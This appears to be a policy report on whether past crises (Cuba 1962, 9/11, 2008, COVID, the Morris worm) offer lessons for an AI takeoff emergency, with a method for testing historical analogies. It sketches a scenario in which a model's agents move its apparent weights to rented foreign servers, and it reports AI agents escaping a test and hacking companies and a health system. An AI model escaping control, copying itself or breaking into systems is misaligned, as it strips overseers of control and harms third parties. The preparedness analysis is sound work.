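# Past government crises and an AI takeoff emergency: where the comparison fails

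## What an AI takeoff emergency is and which past crises it is compared with

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. None has happened yet, though some people who build AI think one is close. An AI takeoff emergency is a situation in which a government must decide within days, either because AI capability is rising very fast or because AI systems are acting outside human control. No government has handled one, so officials and commentators have looked for guidance in past cases where governments made high-stakes decisions in days. They often cite four: the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the days after 11 September 2001, the bank failures of September 2008 and the spread of COVID-19 in March 2020. How much guidance these cases can offer depends first on what sort of event the emergency would be.

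### Takeoff, self-improvement and loss of control

Writers on takeoff classify it by speed but disagree on the labels. The LessWrong forum's entry *AI takeoff* says a soft takeoff lasts years or decades and a hard one lasts minutes, days or months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, as described in the post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. An AI that went from human level to far beyond it in four months would have made a hard takeoff on the forum's scheme and a moderate one on Bostrom's. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react, and this is the distinction that matters for a crisis. Over years, a legislature can pass a law and an agency can hire people to enforce it, but over days or months a government mostly has to use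 the powers and staff it already has. In this report, a fast takeoff therefore means one that takes days to months, and a slow takeoff means one that takes years.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would make a takeoff fast because each advance can speed up the next. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could do the same again. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the research and cases where the gains soon fizzle out, so self-improvement is not in itself an emergency.

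In that broad sense, it has already begun. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reports that its AI systems did about 1% of its research and development on their own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, and 26% by August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and examines what follows if the share keeps rising. Its co-authors include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems would first act as a larger and faster research workforce, then build better AI systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. Software matters most here because a company can put an improved model to work on the next one almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing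 and construction. Whether the loop would run that fast is uncertain, and Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

Ord gives several reasons to fear the self-improvement loop, and two of them concern governments directly. The loop would speed up AI capabilities relative to the slower work of understanding them and deciding what to do. It would also make each new model a bigger jump from the last, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems cause.

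Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. That wording is close to the definition in the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of priorities for AI safety research. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found that they differ on, among other things, whether people could ever regain it. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much broader definition than the Singapore text, counting any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which includes many ordinary malfunctions. A government using the bill's definition would face frequent emergencies, while one using the Singapore definition could hardly be sure it had an emergency until its attempts to regain control had failed.

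Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead. A deviation causes some harm, and people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction. The scale is useful for planning and for reviewing an incident afterward, but on the first day, the people responding may not know which degree they face.

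The two triggers of an emergency can also occur separately, though the hard case is when both occur at once. Capability could rise sharply inside one company's data centre while every system there followed its operators' instructions, and an ordinary AI could escape from a test without a takeoff happening anywhere.

### A call on a Friday afternoon

Suppose the head of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, calls the White House at four o'clock on a Friday. For three weeks, an unreleased model has been doing most of the research on its own successor. Gains that used to take the company a quarter now take about six days, and its researchers no longer follow all the changes the model makes. On Thursday night, the security team discovered that some of the model's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision) had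 rented computers from two foreign cloud companies and moved several large encrypted files there. The files are about the right size to be the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone with enough computing power can run. The team cannot open the files, so it does not know whether copies of the model are running outside the company or whether any copies exist.

By Monday morning, officials have to decide whether to make the firm halt the model, and under what law. They also have to decide whether to ask two other countries to cut off the rented machines, whether to warn Beijing that a weekend break-in might not have been an American operation, and what to tell the public. The firm offers its engineers and says its best tool for finding the copies is the model itself.

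The scenario is invented, and its speed is the most speculative part. Chan and colleagues judge that automated research has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion. The other parts are closer to what companies and reporters described in 2026. In July, agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, which relays reporting by the news site Axios, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that researchers were still looking for ways to contain unreleased models. Those staff spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their claims.

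The firm in the scenario calls the government within a day, which is faster than OpenAI reported a real breach. Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that OpenAI agents hacked into Australia's healthcare system in June, and that the company found the breach only in August and told the Australian government in September. The government would also receive other reports of this kind, and someone there would have to see that this one was different. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would find problematic, most of them with no known real-world harm.

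### The crises people reach for

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and debated in secret with a small group of advisers for six days. He then announced a naval blockade rather than an air strike or an invasion, though any of the three might have led to nuclear war. On 28 October, the thirteenth day, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

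On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and nearly 3,000 people died. Aviation officials cleared US airspace that morning. President George W. Bush and his closest advisers then had to work out who was responsible, whether more attacks were coming and how to respond. Within a week they had chosen Afghanistan as the first target.

During the 2008 financial crisis, officials tried to finish each deal over a weekend, before markets opened on Monday. From Friday 12 to Sunday 14 September, Treasury secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, pressed the heads of the big banks to help find a rescue for the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The effort failed, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion to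 keep it from going bankrupt too.

In March 2020, national and state leaders decided separately how to respond to Covid-19. Italy's government locked down the whole country on 9 March, and President Donald Trump declared a national emergency on the 13th. American state governors began ordering people to stay at home in the following days, and Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, gave the same order on the 23rd. Over those two weeks, each of them had to choose how much of ordinary life to stop, based on case counts that lagged well behind the actual spread of the virus.

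By 2026 these cases, and the atom bomb, had become common comparisons for AI. In September the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that the biggest disasters he had covered, including 9/11 and COVID-19, shared "a failure of imagination". He argued that experts had prepared for such events in theory, but few had pictured suicidal hijackers in commercial airliners or a virus from Wuhan that would kill millions. Siobhan Kennedy's article is about the 1962 comparison, and quotes two researchers on the danger that Washington or Beijing might mistake a runaway AI's actions for a deliberate attack. Another Axios report, which Ya Libnan reposted as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), describes AI executives planning for the political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. It also quotes a Democratic congressional aide who pointed to COVID and the 2008 financial crisis as proof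 that Washington can set party differences aside.

The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present*, discusses what he calls the most obvious analogy of all, an "AI Hiroshima", meaning a first disaster terrible enough to frighten governments into acting together. He doubts that one such disaster would be enough. He notes that even after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took a quarter of a century to come into force, in 1970, and that a handful of states held the weapons in those years. He thinks AI looks more like ten Manhattan Projects, run by corporations in fierce competition.

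Friedman writes about the years before a disaster, Garton Ash writes about the years after one, and the aide was talking about the mood in Congress. All three could be right and still be little help to the people who take the Friday call and need to know what to do by Monday. For them, the relevant history is how Kennedy, Bush, Paulson and the leaders of 2020 gathered facts, made decisions and acted in the time they had.

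### Five claimed differences

The doubts about using that record come down to five claims about how an AI takeoff emergency would differ from the crises in it.

1. There is no precedent for it and no playbook, that is, no response plan that people have written and rehearsed beforehand and that says who does what.
2. The technical knowledge that officials would need sits inside private firms.
3. AI capability could change within days, so that the facts behind a decision might be out of date before the decision took effect.
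4. The adversary may be an AI system and not a state, which could leave nobody to deter or to bargain with.
5. The advisers may themselves be AI, and officials might be unable to tell whether their advice is sound.

Each claim is plausible, but none is obviously true in full. Paulson, for example, also depended on private firms for his facts, since he had to learn the state of Lehman's books largely from bankers.

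It matters whether the claims hold, because a wrong lesson can be worse than none. Many people conclude from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that officials should keep a threat quiet for a few days while they think. President Kennedy could take six days because American planes could watch the missile sites and the Soviet government did not know he had found them. In the Friday scenario, copies might spread during six days of secrecy, while cloud companies that could have stopped them had heard nothing. An official with no precedent in mind would probably ask how fast the copies could spread, but one thinking of 1962 might not. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) makes a similar complaint about comparisons with the atom bomb, arguing that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

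Rejecting every comparison with past crises would also do harm, because some of their lessons still apply. Paulson and Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said afterwards that they had had no legal power to rescue Lehman. Some economists dispute that, but Congress did need until 3 October, after one failed vote, to pass the rescue law that Paulson had asked for in the week after the bankruptcy. A government that lacks a power when a crisis begins will very likely still lack it a few days later, whether or not the crisis involves banks or a human adversary. Someone convinced that AI resembles nothing in the past would ignore that lesson and end up like the country VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe in *Behind the Curtain*, which waits for its first AI disaster, panics, and then makes "rushed, emotional decisions". Chan and colleagues do not mention Lehman, but their advice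 is much the same as the lesson of 2008. They want governments to write their emergency response plans before an intelligence explosion begins, because ordinary policymaking could not keep up with one.

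## How to test whether a lesson from one crisis applies to another

Historians, political scientists and psychologists have studied for about fifty years how people apply lessons from one event to another. Their findings about governments are mostly discouraging, because officials tend to adopt the first comparison that comes to mind and then defend it. The research also suggests how to compare events carefully.

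### Known, unclear and presumed

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May described a method they taught at Harvard. Officials first sort their beliefs about the present situation into known, unclear and presumed. They do the same for the past case that has come to mind, then list the similarities and differences between the two.

On the Friday call imagined earlier, officials would know that encrypted files had gone to computers rented abroad, but it would be unclear what the files held. Someone on the call would probably presume that the company had found all the rented computers, and writing that presumption down might lead someone to check it.

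One of Neustadt and May's main warnings comes from 1976. That February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu strain that scientists thought was related to the 1918 pandemic virus, which had killed more than half a million Americans. About a dozen other soldiers were confirmed to have the same strain, and blood tests suggested that some 200 had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the program in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix.

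Shortform's *Thinking in Time Summary*, a commercial digest of Neustadt and May's book, blames the fixation on 1918 for the neglect of "crucial differences" in 1976. By then, for instance, doctors had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many flu patients in 1918, and nobody had found the new strain outside Fort Dix, an army base. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory panel, asked what new evidence would change the panel's mind, but his colleagues did not pursue the question. Neustadt and May recommend asking it about every presumption. In 1976, one possible answer was the absence of cases outside Fort Dix by the summer, in which case the government would make the vaccine but keep it in storage.

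### Why a long list of differences proves nothing

Neustadt and May's lists are a good start, but a list does not show which items matter. In the American debate over Vietnam, for example, people on both sides drew up lists of differences.

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) studies how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers used history when they decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send combat troops to the South. Khong argues that leaders use a past case to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a response, and then to judge that response's chances of success, its morality and its dangers. In 1965 Johnson and his advisers relied mostly on the Korean War. The comparison made Vietnam look like an invasion from the north that American troops could turn back, and it made China seem likely to join the war if the Americans pushed too far, as it had in 1950. Khong thinks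 this explains why Johnson chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over withdrawal or an all-out attack on the North. Some scholars hold that leaders use such comparisons only to justify decisions to the public after making them. Khong's best evidence against this view is that Johnson's advisers also reasoned from Korea in private.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, told colleagues in an October 1964 memo that South Vietnam differed from South Korea. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, allies who sent troops, a stable local government and an open invasion to repel. In Vietnam it had a shaky government, a population worn out by twenty years of war and an enemy that slipped in slowly. Ball thought the better comparison was France, which had lost its own war in Vietnam after the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security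 adviser, answered with another list of differences. He wrote that France had been a colonial power fighting a war that divided its public, while the United States was helping a people who had asked for help.

Most of the items on both lists were true, but Ball's mattered more. A stable government and an open invasion were among the reasons intervention had worked in Korea, so their absence in Vietnam was a reason to expect a different result. One of the main reasons France had lost was that its enemy could absorb heavy losses, choose when to fight and outlast a foreign army. The Americans would face the same enemy, and the differences Bundy listed did little to reduce those advantages.

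Any two events have many similarities and many differences, so people can find support for either keeping or rejecting a comparison. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that a good analogy carries over the relations between things rather than their properties, especially relations that belong to one connected system of causes. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, students are supposed to understand that small bodies circle a heavier one that attracts them, not that the nucleus is hot and yellow.

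People are much better at judging whether two events have similar causes and effects than at recalling an event that is similar in this way. In an experiment that Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus published in 1993, people read a set of stories and about a week later read some new ones. The new stories mostly reminded them of old ones with similar characters and objects. When asked which pairs made sound comparisons, though, the same people preferred pairs in which one event led to another in the same way. The first crisis an official thinks of is therefore likely to look like the present one, whether or not its causes and effects are similar.

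People seem to reason from past crises even when they know a situation is new. David Patrick Houghton's *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations* (1996) examines the Iran hostage crisis, which began in November 1979 when Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran and their government backed them. President Jimmy Carter's officials regarded this as unprecedented but still reasoned from earlier cases. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought of the *Pueblo*, a Navy ship whose crew North Korea had released in 1968 after eleven months, and favored patient negotiation. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought of Entebbe in Uganda, where Israeli commandos had freed about a hundred hostages in 1976, and favored a raid.

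At Entebbe the hostages were in an airport terminal, so the Israeli planes could land close to them. In Tehran they were in the middle of a large city hundreds of miles from the sea, so the American rescuers needed helicopters and a refueling stop in the desert. In April 1980 too few helicopters reached the desert in working order, and the commander called off the raid. A helicopter then hit a transport plane, and eight servicemen died. The last 52 hostages were freed through negotiation the following January.

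### Four steps

The test below combines Neustadt and May's lists with Gentner's idea that causes are what matter. It starts with the lesson because, as Khong showed, officials draw a set of conclusions from a past case at once, and each may need a different test.

1. **State the lesson.** Put it as an instruction that somebody could follow and that could turn out wrong. "Remember 1918" is not a lesson in this sense, but "vaccinate everyone before the next flu season" is.
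2. **Find its supporting feature.** This is the feature of the past case that made the lesson work. At Entebbe it was a runway beside the hostages.
3. **Ask whether that feature is present now.** If it is, the lesson survives, however much else has changed.
4. **If it is not, ask whether the difference weakens, reverses or strengthens the lesson.**

The lesson from Entebbe, that commandos can free hostages, was weaker without a runway near the hostages, though a raid might still have worked. The lesson from the 1918 flu, to vaccinate everyone early, reversed in 1976. Early vaccination would have saved many lives in 1918 because the virus was spreading everywhere. The 1976 virus was not spreading, so the program could only do harm, and moving faster exposed more people to the vaccine's risks.

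A lesson can apply more strongly to a new crisis even when the feature that supported it is missing, if something else in the new crisis supports it better. One lesson of the 2008 financial crisis is that emergency powers should be in law beforehand, because Congress could not have acted before markets opened on Monday. An escaped AI would not create that deadline, but its copies might spread within hours, which would leave the government even less time than the Treasury had.

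Identifying the feature that made a lesson work is the step most open to error, because nobody can replay Entebbe without the runway. Two checks help. The feature's absence should explain why the lesson failed in other cases, as the lack of a runway helps to explain the failed raid in Iran. Officials should also be able to describe, step by step, how the feature produced the result. The fact that the hostages were Israeli passes neither check. Officials should follow Alexander's example and write down what new fact would change their answer, preferably before a crisis, because few people will do this well during one.

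### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how counting the wrong cases can mislead. Suppose an official finds ten past crises in which leaders delayed a decision by several days to gather facts, and the delay helped in seven. She concludes that leaders should wait. This lesson depends on the threat not growing during the delay. In the present emergency the threat is growing, as it was in only four of the ten past crises, and delay helped in two of those four.

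To turn these counts into estimates, suppose that before looking at any cases she considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). If delay helped in *s* of *n* cases, she estimates the chance that it will help next time as *p* = (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 3).

| Cases she counts | Delay helped | Estimated chance that delay helps | Standard deviation |
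|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| The four that match the present | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| The four in full, the other six at half weight | 4.5 of 7 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

When she counts only the matching cases, her estimate of the chance that waiting helps falls from 0.67 to 0.50, and its standard deviation rises from 0.13 to 0.19. Suppose a failed delay does 1.5 times as much harm as a successful one does good. Then waiting makes sense only if its chance of helping is above 0.60, so she should now act at once, although her first estimate favored waiting.

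Someone who says the present is unlike anything in the past, and so counts no cases, also arrives at 0.50, but with a standard deviation of 0.29. The four matching cases made the estimate considerably less uncertain without changing it.

The invented record is also too small to prove that she picked the right feature. Delay helped in five of the six cases in which the threat was stable and in two of the four in which it grew. On the same uniform prior, there is about a 15% chance that delay works no better against a stable threat than against a growing one. So besides the count she needs a reason, such as an explanation of why delay does more harm when a threat is growing. If she doubts the reason, she can give the six stable-threat cases half weight, as in the table's last row, which puts her estimate just above the level at which waiting is worthwhile.

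Adding more features would not help her. If each feature splits the cases about evenly, requiring a match on three leaves only one or two of the original ten, and requiring a match on five usually leaves none. A critic who lists enough features could therefore dismiss every past case in any crisis, even an ordinary bank run.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Researchers have argued about the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons more than any other comparison with AI. They mostly focus on treaties and agencies that take years to build, so their conclusions are little help in deciding what to do in a weekend. Their arguments are still the best available example of people trying to work out whether a lesson also applies to AI.

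*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. These works commonly acknowledge large differences between the two technologies. AI is software and is hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, it is advancing faster than nuclear technology did, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz still concludes that the comparison is useful, because researchers often use it in ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry between states, treat nuclear failures as warnings, and cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered radical ideas before.

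This is a fair defense of the comparison as an aid to thinking, but before anyone acts on a warning, the conditions behind it should also hold for AI. Hatz's leading example passes this test. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Hatz, citing Boudreaux and colleagues, draws the lesson that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. That lesson depends on one country being ahead and a rival being suspicious, and both are true of AI now. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* reports that China has viewed recent calls for an AI slowdown much as the Soviet Union viewed the Baruch Plan.

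The nuclear lesson people most want to borrow is to control the materials. It worked, to the extent it did, because nobody can build a bomb without uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and can be detected by inspectors. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz describes, argue that advanced computer chips could play a similar part, since they are physical objects and few companies make them. But they also point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nuclear history has no equivalent to the release of a trained model's weights. The lesson is therefore weaker for AI. Controls on chips might slow down a rival training a new model, but they would do much less about a copy already running on somebody else's computers. There is also no obvious threshold at which to apply them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues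 that a country either has the bomb or does not, while the advantage from AI comes in degrees.

The lesson that secrets are hard to keep applies even more strongly to AI than to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies got inside that project, and Hatz reports that Ord concluded from this in 2022 that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Los Alamos was an isolated site under military guard, whereas AI companies work in ordinary cities and compete for each other's staff, and most would struggle to match its security.

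Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, comes closest to asking directly about supporting features. Writing for the research organization RAND, he compared how governments had handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, without naming one as the right model. His advice depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it threatens broad harm, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, an international system like the nuclear one may suit it. If it poses little risk, the looser governance of the internet may do. If it is dangerous and easy to get, genetic engineering is the better guide, and Vermeer advises caution about copying how governments handled encryption. Under this scheme, a model could change categories within days if someone stole its weights, because training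 it might take a huge data center but running it might take only rented machines.

Vermeer also checks how well nuclear governance worked. He counts it a success that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that only ten states have acquired one, when President Kennedy had feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. But he notes that nuclear states keep modernizing their weapons and threatening to use them. Other critics are harsher. According to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on a *Foreign Affairs* article, the nuclear comparison can make the control of nuclear weapons look more successful than it was. If the success behind a lesson did not happen, there is no supporting feature to look for in the new crisis.

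People also disagree about which feature of a past crisis supports the lesson. People often argue that the world will not agree on controls for AI because AI has had no Hiroshima. They assume that shock produced the nuclear treaties. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes that story as too simple, and Garton Ash's point about the quarter-century wait for the Non-Proliferation Treaty also counts against it. Hatz reports that Boudreaux thinks the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons out of other hands. If he is right, officials hoping for an AI agreement should ask whether Washington and Beijing feel equally exposed, which could happen without a disaster and might not happen after one.

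Even a critic like Gibbons finds that one lesson partly holds. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she writes that the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. She finds the comparison useful insofar as it shows the danger of giving one person that much power. A missile kills directly and within half an hour, while a released model causes harm later, through the people who misuse it. That difference does not affect the reason for wanting a second person to agree before anyone acts.

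In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth defends the comparison between the Cold War and the AI race but also explains where it fails. He starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but neither trusts the other enough to try. Players who meet repeatedly can settle into a stable arrangement, as he thinks they did under deterrence. He doubts that AI is stable enough for that, and prefers the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and either may lose control before swerving. In both games, the players are people who want to survive. Kluth says the metaphors fail if AI models become players themselves, because the models do not necessarily share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe, on which deterrence depended.

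## Is there really no precedent and no playbook?

The first claimed difference is that nothing like an AI takeoff emergency has happened before and that nobody has a plan for one. Either statement could be true without the other. The United States has detailed plans for a nuclear war, which has never happened, while governments often lack a usable plan when a familiar kind of disaster occurs.

### Routine emergencies and crises

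Herman Leonard and Arnold Howitt, who study disaster response at Harvard, divide emergencies into routine ones and crises. In a routine emergency, which can still be very large, responders know roughly what they will face and have trained for it. Most Florida hurricanes are routine in this sense. In a crisis, something about the event is new enough that the prepared response does not work, so responders have to find out what is happening and improvise. Leonard and Howitt trace the novelty to an unusual scale, an unfamiliar cause or an unfamiliar combination of causes. Hurricane Katrina was a crisis because of its scale. It flooded most of New Orleans in 2005, and many of the city's police officers and firefighters lost their homes.

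In a routine emergency, a commander directs trained people through steps they know, but in a crisis, leaders need to bring together people with different knowledge, try things and change course when something fails. Officials can easily miss the moment to switch approaches, because some crises look routine at first. When SARS, a new and deadly respiratory virus, appeared in late 2002, hospitals mistook the first cases for ordinary pneumonia, and many of their own staff caught the disease. Officials could misread the Friday call in the same way.

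People who doubt that AI is a special case often point out that every famous crisis was new to those in it. No president before Kennedy had faced Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and no Treasury secretary before Paulson had seen a run on money market funds freeze lending to ordinary companies. But there is a selection effect, because events that routines can handle rarely become famous. American regulators, for example, close failing banks over a weekend so often that few people outside banking notice. The famous crises therefore show that novelty is not peculiar to AI, but they are poor evidence that governments cope well with it.

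The officials in those crises also had more plans than the reply implies. By October 1962 the American military had written plans for an air strike on Cuba and an invasion, and the Navy had begun preparing for a blockade. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, the Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote "Break the Glass", a short plan for the government to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. It became the starting point for the rescue proposal that Paulson sent to Congress in September. In 2016 the staff of President Obama's National Security Council wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of dangerous diseases. President Trump's officials did not use it in 2020 and said that newer plans had replaced it.

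A plan made for a different kind of event can also do harm. Airline crews in 2001 had learned to cooperate with hijackers, because earlier hijackers had usually wanted to land and bargain. The procedure for calling in fighter jets depended on having time to pass a request up through two chains of command. The 9/11 Commission concluded that this procedure was unsuited in every respect to what happened that morning.

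### The worm of 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet from a computer at MIT. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. This one got in through flaws in common mail and user-lookup software, by guessing passwords, and by exploiting settings that let users of one machine log in to another without a password. Morris had it check each machine for an existing copy, but he expected administrators to fake the answer, so he told the program to ignore the answer one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up on the same machines until they could do little else. The worm did not delete files, but within a day it had reached perhaps 6,000 of the 60,000 or so computers then on the internet, a figure that rests on a rough guess made at the time.

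Nobody had the job of raising an alarm. A friend of Morris's posted an anonymous warning in the early hours of 3 November, with instructions for stopping the worm, but an overloaded mail relay delayed it for at least a day. Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, which also cut them off from the fixes others were posting. Administrators telephoned people they happened to know. By luck, a workshop had brought many experts on the affected operating system to Berkeley that week, and a programmer there sent out a first repair before dawn. Groups at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere then worked out how the worm operated, and within a few days most sites were clean.

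Before the end of the year, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had funded the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University. The team gave administrators a number to call, collected reports and sent out warnings. Many countries later set up similar teams.

One lesson people might draw from the Morris worm is that experts who know each other can stop a runaway program in a few days without a plan. But the worm did only what Morris had written, so once the experts understood it, their repairs kept working. The lesson would be much weaker for an AI agent that could notice a repair and look for a way around it. Another lesson is that the people who can stop a program need a way to reach each other that does not depend on the network it is attacking. This lesson still fully applies, because the company in the Friday scenario would have to reach two foreign cloud companies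 quickly, on a weekend, possibly while doubting the security of its own email.

By 2017 Britain had response teams, a new National Cyber Security Centre and a plan, but events still went much as they had in 1988. That May the WannaCry ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. A study by Chatham House, a London research institute, on how crises change the way governments manage technology recounts that some British hospital groups shut down their systems because central advice came too late. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it with local hospitals.

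### Splitting a new danger into familiar parts

The economist James Miller has a different answer to the claim that AI is without precedent. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), he pairs each of thirteen ways an AI far more capable than people could do harm with past cases in which a similar pattern did harm. He wants to show that the fears are not fantasies, and the method works well for that purpose because a critic who calls all thirteen absurd has to explain why similar patterns have repeatedly done harm elsewhere.

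A precedent for a danger is less useful to someone who has to respond, because it often doesn't show what would work. When Spanish soldiers and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire, they showed that a small group with better weapons and new diseases on its side can defeat a much larger one. But the Aztecs tried diplomacy, then war, and lost, so we can learn little from their case about what would have worked.

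Many parts of the Friday scenario have precedents that include a response. The 1988 worm and WannaCry were code that copied itself onto strangers' machines. Lehman was a private company whose trouble threatened everyone and whose condition officials could not judge for themselves. There is also a precedent for an accident that another country might mistake for an attack. In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorize a nuclear launch before the rocket's path showed that it was harmless. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The remedy was to make sure that such warnings reach the crews.

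Splitting the emergency into parts leaves out how the responses affect each other. Disconnecting machines slows a worm, but officials also need the network to trace copies and warn the companies hosting them. Halting the model stops it from improving, but the company says the model is its best tool for finding the copies. Warning Beijing early lowers the risk of a misunderstanding, but it also reveals to a rival that model weights may be on rented computers.

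Japan learned this in March 2011, when an earthquake and a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The country had long experience of earthquakes and tsunamis and had a plan for nuclear accidents, but the plan assumed that everything else would be working. It called for national, local and company officials to meet at an emergency center about five kilometers from the plant. The earthquake knocked out much of the center's power and communications and made it hard to reach. The building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, and the staff left after four days.

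An example with invented numbers shows how much the combination can matter. Suppose a crisis has four parts, and a government would have an 80% chance of handling each one alone. If the parts did not affect each other, the chance of handling all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If doing all four at once, with the same few people, cut the chance for each part to 60%, the overall chance would fall to about 13%. Officials can learn something about the 80% from the record of separate crises, but almost nothing about the fall to 60%. Leonard and Howitt were right to count an unfamiliar combination as a kind of novelty, and that novelty is the best argument that an AI takeoff emergency would be a crisis even if every part of it had happened before.

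### Plans on paper

Researchers began writing about emergency plans for AI well before governments published any. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues found gaps in the US federal government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to three hypothetical threats: an AI system that escapes human control, foreign theft of a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons.

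A year later, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covered loss of control alone. It found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It advised companies to write and practice procedures for raising the alarm, and governments to consider making incident reports compulsory. Stix and colleagues, whose degrees of loss of control were described earlier, published their own playbook the same year.

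For China, the most useful account is *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, November 2025). It reports that Chinese authorities are extending their general emergency framework, which has four phases (prevent, warn, respond and recover), to risks from advanced AI. The authorities were still working out what to do in the first two phases. For these, the paper suggests the sort of safety policies that Western AI companies publish, in which a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and decides in advance what protections each result would require. China has an advantage because its officials can add AI to a system they already use for floods and industrial accidents. Despite its title, the paper is mostly about what to do before an emergency.

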